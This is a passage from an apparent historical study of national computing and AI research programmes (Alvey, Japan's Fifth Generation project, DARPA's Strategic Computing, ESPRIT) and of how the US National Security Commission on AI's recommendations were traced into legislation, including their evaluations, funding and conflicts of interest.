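Brian Oakley became director. As secretary of the research council and a member of Alvey's committee, he had helped to write the recommendations he now had to carry out. On 1 June 1983 he, Clarke and Thomas moved into an office in Millbank Tower where, somebody told Keliher, "there was not even a paper clip". Thatcher wanted hardly any staff, and the press reported five. Oakley persuaded the industry department, the defence ministry and the research council, the three public sponsors, to contribute ten people each. One civil servant claimed that nobody told the Prime Minister. The small board of industrialists also grew, to fifteen members by 1984–85. These stories come from anonymous officials and may be embellished, but the membership lists confirm the board's growth.

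GEC, Logica, ICL and Plessey each lent the programme a director for one of its parts, while the defence ministry supplied the director for VLSI and the research council the director for AI. Firms and universities submitted joint proposals, which the staff discussed with them. Staff would suggest a missing partner, point out that another group had a similar idea, or say that the work did not fit the strategy. By the final version they had, in one staff member's word, "massaged" the proposals so heavily that most succeeded. Some of the partnerships arranged this way later ended in contract disputes.

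By April 1984 the directorate had received more than 200 applications, according to Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, in the Commons (Hansard, 1984). He had just announced the first major contract, for a software engineering project called ASPECT. The contract was worth £3.6 million over three years, and the project brought together four companies, including ICL and a GEC subsidiary, with the universities of York and Newcastle upon Tyne. Project partners had to agree in advance who could use the results and on what terms, which sometimes took lawyers months.

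The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because a director on loan from a company could approve up to £250,000 on his own authority, sometimes for a project in which his company was a partner. Contentious cases went to all the directors together, and Keliher does not suggest that anyone acted improperly. Administration caused more trouble in practice. The defence ministry handled the chip contracts, the research council the university grants and the directorate the rest, all by different rules. Research council officials sometimes came close to reversing decisions the directorate had made.

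Oakley also had to buy computers for the researchers. Ten years earlier, the argument had been about whether to pay for American machines. This time he chose the Series 63, a new and untried GEC model, purely out of patriotism. He later called the purchase "an expensive mistake" in a memoir of the programme written with the journalist Kenneth Owen. Ostler (1990), reviewing the memoir in *The Alvey Programme*, complained that it did not give the cost in pounds or in wasted years of work.

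Some projects were meant to show the technologies working together in ordinary life. In a Lords debate in January 1984, the Earl of Bessborough listed six that were at the study stage (Hansard, 1984). ICL and the social security department proposed to help the public with complicated legislation. GEC was working with Edinburgh's AI department on a system that would turn a design into a finished product. Plessey wanted to build a word processor that took dictation.

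Lord Flowers, who as chairman of the research council had commissioned Lighthill, spoke in the same debate. He called himself an enthusiast for the programme but "not an unqualified enthusiast". He thought its greatest deficiency was that researchers were pushing technology forward before anyone had asked enough about the people who would use it. He worried that defence staff were too prominent in the chip programme and might misjudge the commercial market. He also thought Britain should aim to educate and employ at least twice as many graduates in the field within five years if the programme was to produce results within a decade.

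### What the evaluators found

Keliher's interviews are good evidence of how people made decisions and who got their way, but weaker evidence of results, because he finished in November 1987, before many projects had. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published its value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, in March 1988. That was only four years after the first major contract, which was early to look for sales.

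The official evaluation took the longest. The government had commissioned independent evaluators by October 1985, when the junior industry minister John Butcher promised to publish their work (Hansard, 1985). Teams from the universities of Sussex and Manchester studied the programme while it was running. Guy and Georghiou described this approach to a United Nations seminar in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (1989). One of the teams' methods was co-nomination analysis, in which researchers name others working on related problems and the evaluators map who is named alongside whom. The final report, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), by Guy, Georghiou and others, was more than 200 pages long.

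Cunningham and Gök (2012) report in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Policies to Support Collaboration for R&D* that the evaluators set out to assess how far the programme had met its broader objectives and what industrialists, academics and officials could learn from it, not to measure its impacts. The evaluation's findings therefore cover implementation more than effects.

The evaluators were most positive about collaboration. Almost 200 of the more than 300 projects joined academic and industrial teams, and the evaluators judged the programme particularly successful at building links between the two. Companies gained from working with academics, but academics got less access to industrial expertise in return, and companies shared little know-how with each other. Smaller firms and smaller projects sometimes found that the drawbacks of working together outweighed the benefits. In *Look Back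 in Alvey*, Oakley agreed about the links between universities and industry. Keliher accepted that the programme had created a community, but he thought the large defence and telecommunications firms had steered it towards their own short-term interests.

The three accounts largely agree about skills. The evaluators found that the programme had strengthened the British research community in important areas, and Oakley credited it with a pool of highly skilled technologists. One of Keliher's sources, an industrialist, estimated that 700 or 800 specialists were available when the programme began and about 2,000 a few years later, though the separate education programme must account for part of any increase. Somebody in the directorate told Keliher that it might have used 50 per cent more money, but not three or four times as much, because "we just didn't have the people". The evaluators recommended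 that governments never support research of this kind without also acting on skill shortages.

The commercial results were poor. Oakley wrote that the programme had introduced new techniques into industry but had not yet led to many commercially successful new products. By August 1987 Plessey had suspended work on its dictating word processor, and GEC had abandoned several chip projects, one worth £8.6 million. The evaluators concluded that support for pre-competitive research was "necessary but insufficient" to make a whole industry more competitive. Keliher argued that a policy written by defence contractors had left the industry more dependent on the government.

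Nobody established how much of the research would have happened without the programme. When an MP asked in 1985 what share of British research in advanced information technology the programme was paying for, Butcher replied that the data did not exist in that detail. A civil servant in the industry department told Keliher that the large companies would have done the chip work anyway, with their own money or the defence ministry's. Bill Fawcett, who directed the chip programme, said in Oakley's memoir that the opposite would also have been a problem, because if public money was paying GEC and Plessey for research they did not want to do, either the programme or the companies had got something wrong.

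The evaluators judged that the programme had given value for money, with benefits outweighing costs for the great majority of academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones. This is probably weaker evidence than it sounds. Universities paid nothing and firms paid half, so if the teams were weighing their own costs, a project could easily be worthwhile to them and still be a bad bargain for the country.

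### The Bide committee

In January 1986, with two years of the programme left, the Confederation of British Industry sponsored a committee to decide what should come next. Sir Austin Bide chaired it, and the relevant government departments supported it heavily. About 135 people served on the committee and its working groups, compared with 26 for Alvey's. Many came from organisations that bought computers, including Tesco, Sainsbury and Rolls-Royce, whereas Alvey's committee had heard from very few users.

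Bide's committee reported in November 1986. Its main new proposal, which addressed Lord Flowers's complaint, was for suppliers and users to build working systems together, such as electronic payment in shops or safe control of railway signals. Further research would serve the needs that these projects revealed. The committee asked for £550 million for research and at least £500 million for applications over five years. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported the total in dollars for American readers. The government would pay £425 million of the total, more than twice its contribution to Alvey, and about £135 million of that would go to ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme.

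The government did not reply for a year. The June 1987 election brought new ministers to the department. One of them, Kenneth Clarke, told a conference in July that industry should pay more as research came closer to the market, which suggested he would be reluctant to fund a proposal for applications. A Treasury official told Keliher that the department had still not submitted Bide's request. GEC cited the uncertainty as its reason for dropping its chip projects. By October the evaluators were warning that research teams were already breaking up.

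In April 1988 the MP Jeremy Bray told the Commons that the government had substituted the second phase of ESPRIT for a follow-on programme, leaving a gap in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). A smaller domestic programme followed. Ostler, a former assistant director in the department that ran it, compared Alvey's £200 million over five years with less than £60 million over three years for its successor. By those figures, public spending fell from £40 million a year to under £20 million. He also wrote that the government had cut off 90 per cent of the money for domestic collaboration, but his figures do not support that claim.

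Timothy Walker, who directed Alvey's successor, argued for stopping on the grounds that the work was done if Alvey had broken down the barriers to collaboration, and not worth repeating if it had not. Ostler objected that research depends on people believing their work has a future, and that the government had created a community of researchers and then made them less certain of their prospects. Walker's argument also did not fit Bide's proposal very well, since Bide wanted to spend much of the money on something Alvey had barely tried.

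### The industrial aim

By almost any reasonable measure, the government implemented most of what the Alvey committee recommended. Ministers accepted the four areas, scale, collaboration plan and directorate it proposed, and the directorate committed £150 million to firms for 198 projects of the kind the committee had described. But the committee had said the country needed the programme to improve its position in world markets, and Jenkin, too, had spoken of products that British firms could sell in competition with the rest of the world. By the director's own account, few such products had appeared.

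Part of the trouble goes back to the committee's first meeting. Alvey recalled in Oakley's memoir that he had wanted to begin with the market and present something like a business case. After arguing for this for about an hour, he gave up and agreed to talk about enabling technologies. Keliher found that some civil servants had also wanted a market-led programme, but the companies had talked them out of it. Apart from its sentence on world markets, the committee set no commercial target that anyone could later check. Ostler, who had worked as a consultant to companies, thought the committee had answered the wrong question, because a firm needs to know how to acquire and use a new technique, and doing the research itself is only one way to do that.

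The programme's defenders argue that research so far from the market could not be expected to yield products in five years, and even Lord Flowers had been thinking of a decade. The government then declined to fund the stage at which results might have become products, so the full plan was never tested. On this view, the programme should be judged by what it could deliver, which was trained people and a habit of working together. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* praised it for both, reporting that it had drawn leading scientists back to Britain and become a model for joint research elsewhere in Europe.

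Oakley's defence was that research support cannot succeed in a hostile economy. High interest rates had discouraged British firms from investing in new products for years, and the director of a research programme could do nothing about them. He was not a neutral judge, but he was frank about his own mistakes, and the official evaluators came to a similar view of what research money can do alone. The excuse is better for Oakley than for the Alvey committee, because British manufacturers had been complaining about interest rates since at least 1980, two years before the committee met to decide what the industry needed.

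## Evaluations: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American and European programmes

An advisory committee produced the Japanese announcement that worried British visitors in October 1981. In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center to study a computer that would break with existing theory. In 1979 the center brought together specialists from universities, government and industry, along with computer users. Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relayed to American readers a history by Koichi Furukawa, who later worked on the project. According to Furukawa, the committee held well over 100 meetings, had about as many members, and took until the end of 1981 to settle the technology and the timetable.

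MITI needed little persuading to do something ambitious. According to Furukawa, people were already discussing a change in the purpose of Japan's national computing projects. Earlier projects had helped Japanese industry catch up with foreign rivals. The thinking was that, now that it largely had, the next project should take risks and contribute something new to science. The committee influenced which project MITI chose. Its members discussed five technologies, including advanced workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, before they proposed a machine that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

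The Fifth Generation planners wanted their machine to run logic programs. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, and the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother, it can find Carl's grandmother without instructions on how to search. Each application of a rule counts as one logical inference. Often several rules might apply at once, so many processors could in principle explore them at the same time, while an ordinary computer would take them in turn.

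The committee asked for a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. The best systems of the time managed about 40,000, so even the lower figure meant a 2,500-fold increase. The committee allowed ten years for the work, in three stages.

MITI accepted the committee's plan and carried it out more fully than governments have carried out the advice of most AI committees. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with private companies. The ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and 25 billion on the last four, which included an extra year for improvements and evaluation. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million.

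### What the foreign evaluators found

ICOT invited foreign scientists to judge the results at its final conference in Tokyo. They met on 3 June 1992. According to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the session was closed so that everyone could speak freely, and the Japanese participants were to use the visitors' comments in the final evaluation report. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had led ICOT's research, chaired the session.

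The evaluators were experts, but few were disinterested. The *Proceedings of the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* contain reports by Keith Clark and Ehud Shapiro, whose programming languages ICOT had studied when it designed its own. Shapiro's *Report* (1992) describes the session as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to ask them to keep ICOT going. He added that, as far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated their remarks, so perhaps they agreed because they were right. The evaluators' praise still deserves some skepticism, and their criticism probably deserves extra weight.

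David Warren, who had worked on the Prolog compiler at Edinburgh and was by then at Bristol, wrote the fullest technical assessment. His *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* confirmed that ICOT's parallel machine made more than 100 million inferences per second, which he thought quite remarkable. The comparison with 1981 slightly overstates ICOT's progress, because an inference in KL1, ICOT's own language, did a little less work than one in Prolog, the standard logic programming language.

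The project had begun with Prolog, but Prolog had no built-in way to run many processes at once. KL1 made this possible by committing a program to one of the available rules, with no going back to try another. Warren thought this gave up too much. Programmers lost Prolog's automatic search and had to work out for themselves how to make their programs parallel, which moved the project away from its original aim of describing a problem and leaving the machine to solve it. Warren was developing a rival system that found the parallelism automatically, so he had a stake in the argument.

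His criticism of the hardware is harder to dismiss, because most of the speakers Shapiro heard also doubted its long-term value. ICOT had designed special computers for logic programs, but by 1992, Warren wrote, advanced commercial processors equalled or beat its single-user machines at running them. He thought it very possible that commercial computers with many processors could also come close to ICOT's large parallel machine, if somebody ported the software to them.

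Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, still believed that special hardware had an advantage for logic, but explained that general-purpose machines improve so much while engineers are building a special one that they may make up the difference. If ordinary processors quadruple in speed every three years, a special design that starts 16 times faster will lose its lead in six years unless its makers can improve it just as quickly. Makers of ordinary processors can spread the cost of each improvement over a huge number of customers, and ICOT had almost none.

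The industrial results were much weaker than the technical ones. Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar laboratory owned by the computer companies Bull, ICL and Siemens, said in *Report on FGCS Project* that nobody could dispute the project's scientific success, but he had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end. He saw few real applications and no direct effect on the Japanese manufacturers, although they had supplied ICOT with staff and worked as its subcontractors. When the manufacturers began to build parallel computers, he expected them to draw heavily on the engineers ICOT had trained.

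ICOT had written demonstration programs for chip design, molecular biology and legal reasoning, among other subjects. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found them of very high quality but thought that people had done similar things on conventional computers. Gallaire suggested that ICOT try an ordinary program such as a payroll package and compare the cost of writing and running it with the cost using conventional methods. Warren also asked for comparisons with the best conventional alternatives, which were needed to show whether the new approach was better.

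Bibel wrote that an economist would have to call the project a total failure, since its economic impact in 1992 was "probably close to zero". He thought this was the wrong test for basic research, whose benefits might take many years to appear and could then be enormous. He also said the public had mistaken the project's broad vision for its targets. This defence is reasonable, since the committee had formally promised a prototype of a certain speed and ICOT delivered it. But the announcement had also encouraged much larger hopes, which Warren acknowledged would make it hard for the world at large to see the project as a success.

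One evaluator, Treleaven, argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the launch had pushed Japanese companies to move major resources into software, and that they had overtaken the Europeans as a result. He gave no figures, and he had briefly worked at ICOT. He also thought the most valuable part of the project was the plan, because writing it had brought Japan's experts together, collected the best information from abroad and sent the result to industry.

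Warren thought that nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, with milestones and deliverable machines, and that the schedule had kept ICOT from changing direction. By Michard's count, ICOT had grown from about 40 researchers to about 200, but most came from the companies for three years and then returned to them. Warren believed that ICOT could not choose most of these researchers. The committee's thoroughness, which helped to get the project funded, may therefore have made it harder to run.

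MITI extended the work on a small scale with a two-year project, begun in April 1993, to move KL1 and its software onto ordinary computers, roughly as the evaluators had urged. Their advice may not have been the reason, because Warren had already heard that MITI was eager to have foreign partners in any extension.

### DARPA's billion dollars

Strategic Computing, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was the largest American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Its history is unusually well documented. DARPA commissioned the study that became Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), then argued with their university over who would control the findings and withdrew its funding. Roland and Shiman never got complete access to the agency's files, but they found better papers in the garages and attics of former employees.

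Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme. He wanted to build up university research in chips, computer design and AI, and expected useful applications to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a new recruit, rewrite the proposal around military uses. The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" and planned one demonstration project for each armed service.

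| Project | Service | Plan in 1983 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | A driverless scout that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h and report what it found | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | A computer assistant for navigation, aircraft systems and tactics | DARPA cancelled it after it had yielded some useful components |
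| Battle management | Navy | A system to assess enemy forces and suggest and test plans of attack | The Navy got two useful planning and analysis systems |

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experience. The largest of the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The land vehicle needed about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, on a computer small enough to fit on board. Its designers therefore had to start work on a vehicle whose computer, vision system and software did not yet exist. Roland and Shiman think this was the programme's basic flaw, because engineers can schedule the assembly of parts they already have, as they did for the Apollo spacecraft, but cannot predict when they will invent new ones.

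Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon official responsible for defence research, asked the Defense Science Board, a standing panel of outside advisers, to study the military uses of the new computers. DARPA paid for the study, and one of its managers served as executive secretary. The panel endorsed the three projects in its report of December 1984, a year after Congress had voted the first money.

Two members of the panel dissented. Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's best-known software, feared wasting "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for solution. He recommended powerful small computers instead, which he thought the market was already developing well. Roland and Shiman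 think he correctly predicted where computing was going. The dissents made no difference, because the panel's job was largely to win support for a decision the agency had already made, which is fairly close to what Weiss called tactical use.

Strategic Computing met or exceeded its targets for speech recognition and language programs, and it helped to prove that computers with very many processors could work, although they were hard to program. Roland and Shiman report, without testing it, the claim that DART, a logistics program added later, helped American forces so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems, which had looked the most promising in 1983, were the greatest disappointments.

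Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985, and Congress began to cut spending to reduce the deficit. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that they would achieve neither Cooper's applications nor Kahn's machine intelligence. They moved the programme's money towards very fast computers for numerical problems, under the name "high performance computing", and let the old name fade without ever announcing that the programme had failed. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not follow it up. MITI and the British government had invited outsiders to evaluate their programmes, whereas Roland had to file a freedom of information request to learn the cost of Strategic Computing, which the Pentagon's accounts put at $1,000,417,775.68.

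### ESPRIT and Britain's part in it

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, began in 1984. It was much larger than Alvey but worked in a similar way, funding joint pre-competitive research by companies, universities and research institutes across the European Community. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) gives its cost as 4.7 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency, later replaced by the euro) over ten years.

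In *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technology* (1992), the Commission of the European Communities, which ran the programme, listed 721 major results by the middle of that year. Of these, 417 had contributed directly to products or services, 72 had contributed to international standards, and 232 were tools and methods in use outside the programme. The programme had also trained more than 5,000 students in chip design, well over its target.

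The list included the ARM processor, a fast, cheap, low-power chip that the British company Acorn had developed. Apple had just chosen it for its Newton pocket computer. General-purpose processors like it were overtaking ICOT's special machines. But the Commission did not estimate what Acorn would have done without ESPRIT, or make such an estimate for any of the other 720 results.

An independent board reviewed ESPRIT's second phase in 1992. It found good technological results and many new standards. The great majority of industrial participants reported that their projects had contributed significantly to new products and services. However, the board thought the link between research and product development was too loose, especially in large companies, and advised the Commission to concentrate on fewer subjects.

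Alvey's evaluators had reached much the same conclusion about pre-competitive research a year earlier. The Commission was already trying a remedy with several firms that had agreed to manufacture flat screens together. ESPRIT paid for the research their factory needed but not for the factory. The firms had thus committed to using the results before the research began, which the Alvey directorate had never required of its partners.

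British policy towards ESPRIT depended partly on rivalry within Whitehall. Ringrose interviewed about 80 people and found that officials competed for budgets and responsibilities. This competition shaped what Britain did where ministers set no consistent objectives, kept no close watch and had no effective committee to settle disputes. British participation was not a considered response to any report. Instead of Bide's programme, ministers chose ESPRIT's second phase, which was weaker at putting research to use, the task Bide had thought most urgent.

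### What officials wanted before October 1981

Treleaven credited the Tokyo conference with most of this activity. He wrote that the government delegations had concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers. The European Commission had responded with ESPRIT and Britain with Alvey. Warren also thought that the perceived "threat" (his quotation marks) had stimulated Alvey, along with MCC, a research company owned jointly by American electronics firms. If they were right, Japan's presentation at the conference led to more spending than any committee's recommendations had.

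Kahn's case only partly fits this. DARPA's funding had fallen in real terms for most of the 1970s, and he agreed to head its computing office in 1979 on condition that the office's budget would grow. It had reached $82 million by 1982, but Kahn wanted more because he believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He put the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were announcing their programme, so he had wanted the money for at least two years before he could cite Japan as a reason.

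Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back believing that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach, but they still used the threat of Japanese competition to seek funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. Congress was easy to alarm. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had just published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck, warning that Japan was about to dominate AI, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. When Cooper asked for $50 million for the first year, a senior congressional aide told him he should be spending substantially more. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

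In a summer study in 1981, just before the announcement, the Defense Science Board ranked 17 technologies that could greatly improve American weapons. It put very fast military chips first, machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. The Pentagon's programme for the chips was to cost $320.5 million over six years. Strategic Computing, which concentrated on machine intelligence and supercomputers, eventually cost about three times as much. The comparison is rough because Strategic Computing also paid for work on chips, but it seems unlikely that the board's advice alone would have led to that spending.

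Kahn justified his first written proposal, in September 1982, by Japanese competition, but in the May 1983 version he cited the Soviet Union instead, with little change to the research. DeLauer had told Cooper that Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years, so a capable DARPA director might well have found money for computing even without the Japanese project, though probably less of it, and later.

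The European evidence is similar. The Community's trade in information technology went from a surplus in 1975 to a deficit of about $9 billion by 1983, as Ringrose reports, and European companies were as worried about American competitors as about Japanese ones. In Britain, Alvey's promoters began work because of the research council's planned cut, before anyone flew to Tokyo. In all three places people already wanted the programmes, and the Japanese announcement gave them an argument that treasuries and legislatures would listen to. The claim about fear is therefore mostly right about the size of the budgets, but committees and officials decided what the money would buy.

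The fear also rested on a poor estimate of Japanese spending. Kahn wrote in his 1982 proposal that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. MITI spent about $417 million on the whole project over 11 years, less than half of what DARPA spent on its response, though the companies that lent ICOT their engineers may have borne some further costs.

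## Wording traced into law: four bodies whose advice reached legislators

Researchers can trace advice into legislation by comparing texts instead of relying on what officials remember. They look for a report's definitions, lists or unusual phrases in later statutes and resolutions. They also check whether anybody had used the wording earlier, since advisers borrow too, and read the bills in between to find out who passed it on. A shared sentence of thirty words is strong evidence of copying, but a shared idea, such as making companies report accidents, is weak evidence because many people may have had it.

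Even a perfect match between a report and a law proves only where the law's wording came from, not whether legislators would have acted without the report or whether officials obeyed the law afterwards.

### The commission that drafted its own bills

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act it passed in 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. Other seats went to Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to Simonite's Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021).

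The commission's final report was due in March 2021, too late for the defence act for 2021. Congress passes a defence act every year, which makes it useful for passing small measures that would never get a vote of their own. The commissioners therefore decided to publish advice every quarter, timed to the budget calendar. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of bill text, complete except for the section numbers, and the staff added that they deferred to Congress's own drafters. That first batch contained 43 recommendations, according to Defense News' *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020).

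James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for emerging threats, took up much of the list that summer. Bill Sponsor sets out the contents of the House bill, which had seven consecutive sections on a steering committee on emerging technology, AI training for human resources staff, unclassified workspaces for people awaiting security clearance, electronic portfolios in hiring, self-directed AI training, part-time jobs for university professors, and microelectronics. The commission had made proposals on the same subjects in the same order in March, so someone in the House had evidently followed its memo.

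### Four proposals and what became of them

The closest copying is in the plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared system to give university researchers computing power and data that only companies could afford. The commission's draft defined it as a cloud-based system that would keep computing power alongside public data already prepared for AI, with teaching tools and user support. The definition in the U.S. Code matches the draft for 37 words in a row but leaves out "cloud-based". Four commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing, so the deletion may have been more than an editorial change, but the statute does not explain it.

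Congress changed the task much more than the definition, replacing a pilot programme with a study. The commission's draft gave a task force 180 days to plan a five-year pilot, which an agency would then run. The commission wanted $25 million for the first year. In the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Congress instead directed the task force "to investigate the feasibility and advisability" of such a resource and to propose a roadmap. The White House announced the study in June 2021 in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, but on a president's order. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still working on a text to establish the full resource in law.

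The commission was not the only group to propose the idea either. In a footnote, it acknowledged a similar proposal from 22 universities, led by Stanford. Two Stanford professors had published that proposal the same month. Without the commission, the universities' campaign might well have led to a task force, though probably one with a different definition.

The commission succeeded more fully with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's main AI office. The center's director reported through the department's chief information officer. The commission wanted him to report to the Secretary of Defense, or to the deputy secretary if the Secretary delegated the job, and Congress chose the deputy. Langevin acknowledged the commission's advice at the time, saying that his subcommittee had acted "in line with the recommendations" (Breaking Defense, 2020). But Congress was already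 inclined this way. A year earlier it had made another Pentagon innovation office report to the deputy secretary, a precedent the commission cited.

The effect is harder to see. In March 2021 the centre's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, said that an integrated, AI-driven enterprise for warfighting "still eludes us", according to Defense Daily. The new reporting line had been in place for only ten weeks, probably too short a time to fix that. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office for data and AI. The new office's chief also reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering.

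Congress greatly weakened the steering committee that the commission proposed. The commission's text began "There is established" and named three chairs, the deputy secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior intelligence official. The commissioners argued that the Pentagon could create such a committee without legislation, but that a statute would protect it when leaders changed. Congress only permitted the Secretary of Defense to set one up, and ended the permission on 1 October 2024, according to *DOD: Steering committee on emerging technology*. The law therefore gave the committee almost none of the protection the commissioners wanted. A year after passing this section, Congress amended it to add the Director of National Intelligence beside the Secretary, according to AGORA's *Improvements Relating to Steering Committee on Emerging Technology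 and National Security Threats*. This restored a little of the original design.

The proposal also revived an earlier panel with the same three chairs, which had overseen defence innovation from 2014 until the Pentagon dissolved it in 2018. Work had been deputy secretary for most of that time, and he brought the idea to the commission as its vice chair. Someone who compared only the memo with the statute would wrongly credit the commission with the idea.

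Congress never created the most ambitious of the four, a United States Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government. The commission proposed it in the summer of 2020 along with a reserve corps of civilian experts, and NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) listed both among its bolder ideas. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told two House committees that the shortage of talent was the greatest obstacle to getting the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. Senators showed more interest in scholarships, a cheaper remedy that didn't require a campus, a faculty or a budget lasting decades. Gary Peters and Cory Gardner introduced a bill to offer them in return for government service, which the *Legislative Roundup* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described as based on a commission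 recommendation.

Congress also did not adopt the other large proposals in the testimony, a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President and a National Technology Foundation. The commission had the most influence when its requests fitted into one section of a bill.

### Nineteen recommendations or 190 laws

At least one later account exaggerated the commission's success. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), published in The Batch, a newsletter for people who work in AI, cited Wired in reporting that Congress and others had enshrined the commission's recommendations "in over 190 laws" that year alone. But Simonite's Wired article has no such figure. He reported the commission's statement that the defence act passed in December 2020 included 19 of its recommendations, and remarked that the United States had few laws specifically about AI. The Batch also gave the figure of 19, from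 a former spokesperson for the commission.

The larger number cannot be right. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* found at least four laws with AI provisions from the entire 2019–2020 Congress. Perhaps someone added a zero to 19, or counted recommendations or clauses as laws.

Nineteen is fairly high by comparison, but it is the commission's own count. It gives an implementation rate of 44 per cent for the 43 recommendations of March 2020. The commission made another 66 recommendations in October, when the defence bill was nearly finished, and including those lowers the rate to 17 per cent. Including the July proposals would lower it further.

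At about the same time, Congress created a sister body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, to study cyber attacks. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, reported that Congress was about to adopt 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the same defence act. Langevin was a member of that commission, which must have helped. *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020), a table published by the National Security Archive, matches each recommendation with sections of the act. One recommendation matches seven sections, so counting sections would give a higher total than counting recommendations.

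Some of the advice also matched existing plans. The commission asked Congress to double spending on non-defence AI research to about $2 billion for 2021, but the White House had already promised in February 2020 to double it by 2022, so both could have claimed credit for an increase.

### Who benefited, and what came next

NSCAI's *Final Report* again came with draft legislation and draft executive orders. The commission continued for another six months to promote the report. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, said the staff would spend "an enormous amount of time socializing our recommendations", particularly for the next defence act. Few advisory bodies budget time for promotion, and the members of Alvey's committee had to wait while Whitehall argued.

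Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a former Google employee who had organised protests there against military work, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" and objected that it was writing legislation that could send hundreds of millions of dollars to large technology companies. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that it mostly wanted faster adoption of AI and had not recommended a comprehensive privacy law. His organisation had sued to obtain the commission's documents, including members' ethics forms, and received them with the details blacked out. Bajraktari answered that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that legislators and agencies had appointed them. Both sides make fair points, and comparing texts cannot show whether a clause's author wanted better research or more customers. But the companies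 with seats sold what several clauses would have the government buy, which was reason enough for Congress to examine the drafts closely.

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on the board. It has no sponsor in government, so nobody has a duty to respond to it.

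In October 2025 SCSP and the chipmaker Nvidia launched a task force on AI and jobs. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) followed in May and left the recommendations for later. The final report makes 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), which summarised it on 2 December 2026. The task force found no sign of mass unemployment from AI in current data and mixed evidence on hiring. It asked governments, companies and schools to act, ideally within two years, on better labour statistics, subsidised access to AI, paid training posts for beginners and a fund for displaced workers.

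None of this is law, and no government has confirmed funding for it. One proposal, for a Civilian Technology Service Academy, sounds much like the academy Congress did not adopt in 2020. The conflict of interest has also returned, because Nvidia sells most AI chips, and a public subsidy for AI accounts and computing centres would probably increase demand for them.

### Europe's seven requirements

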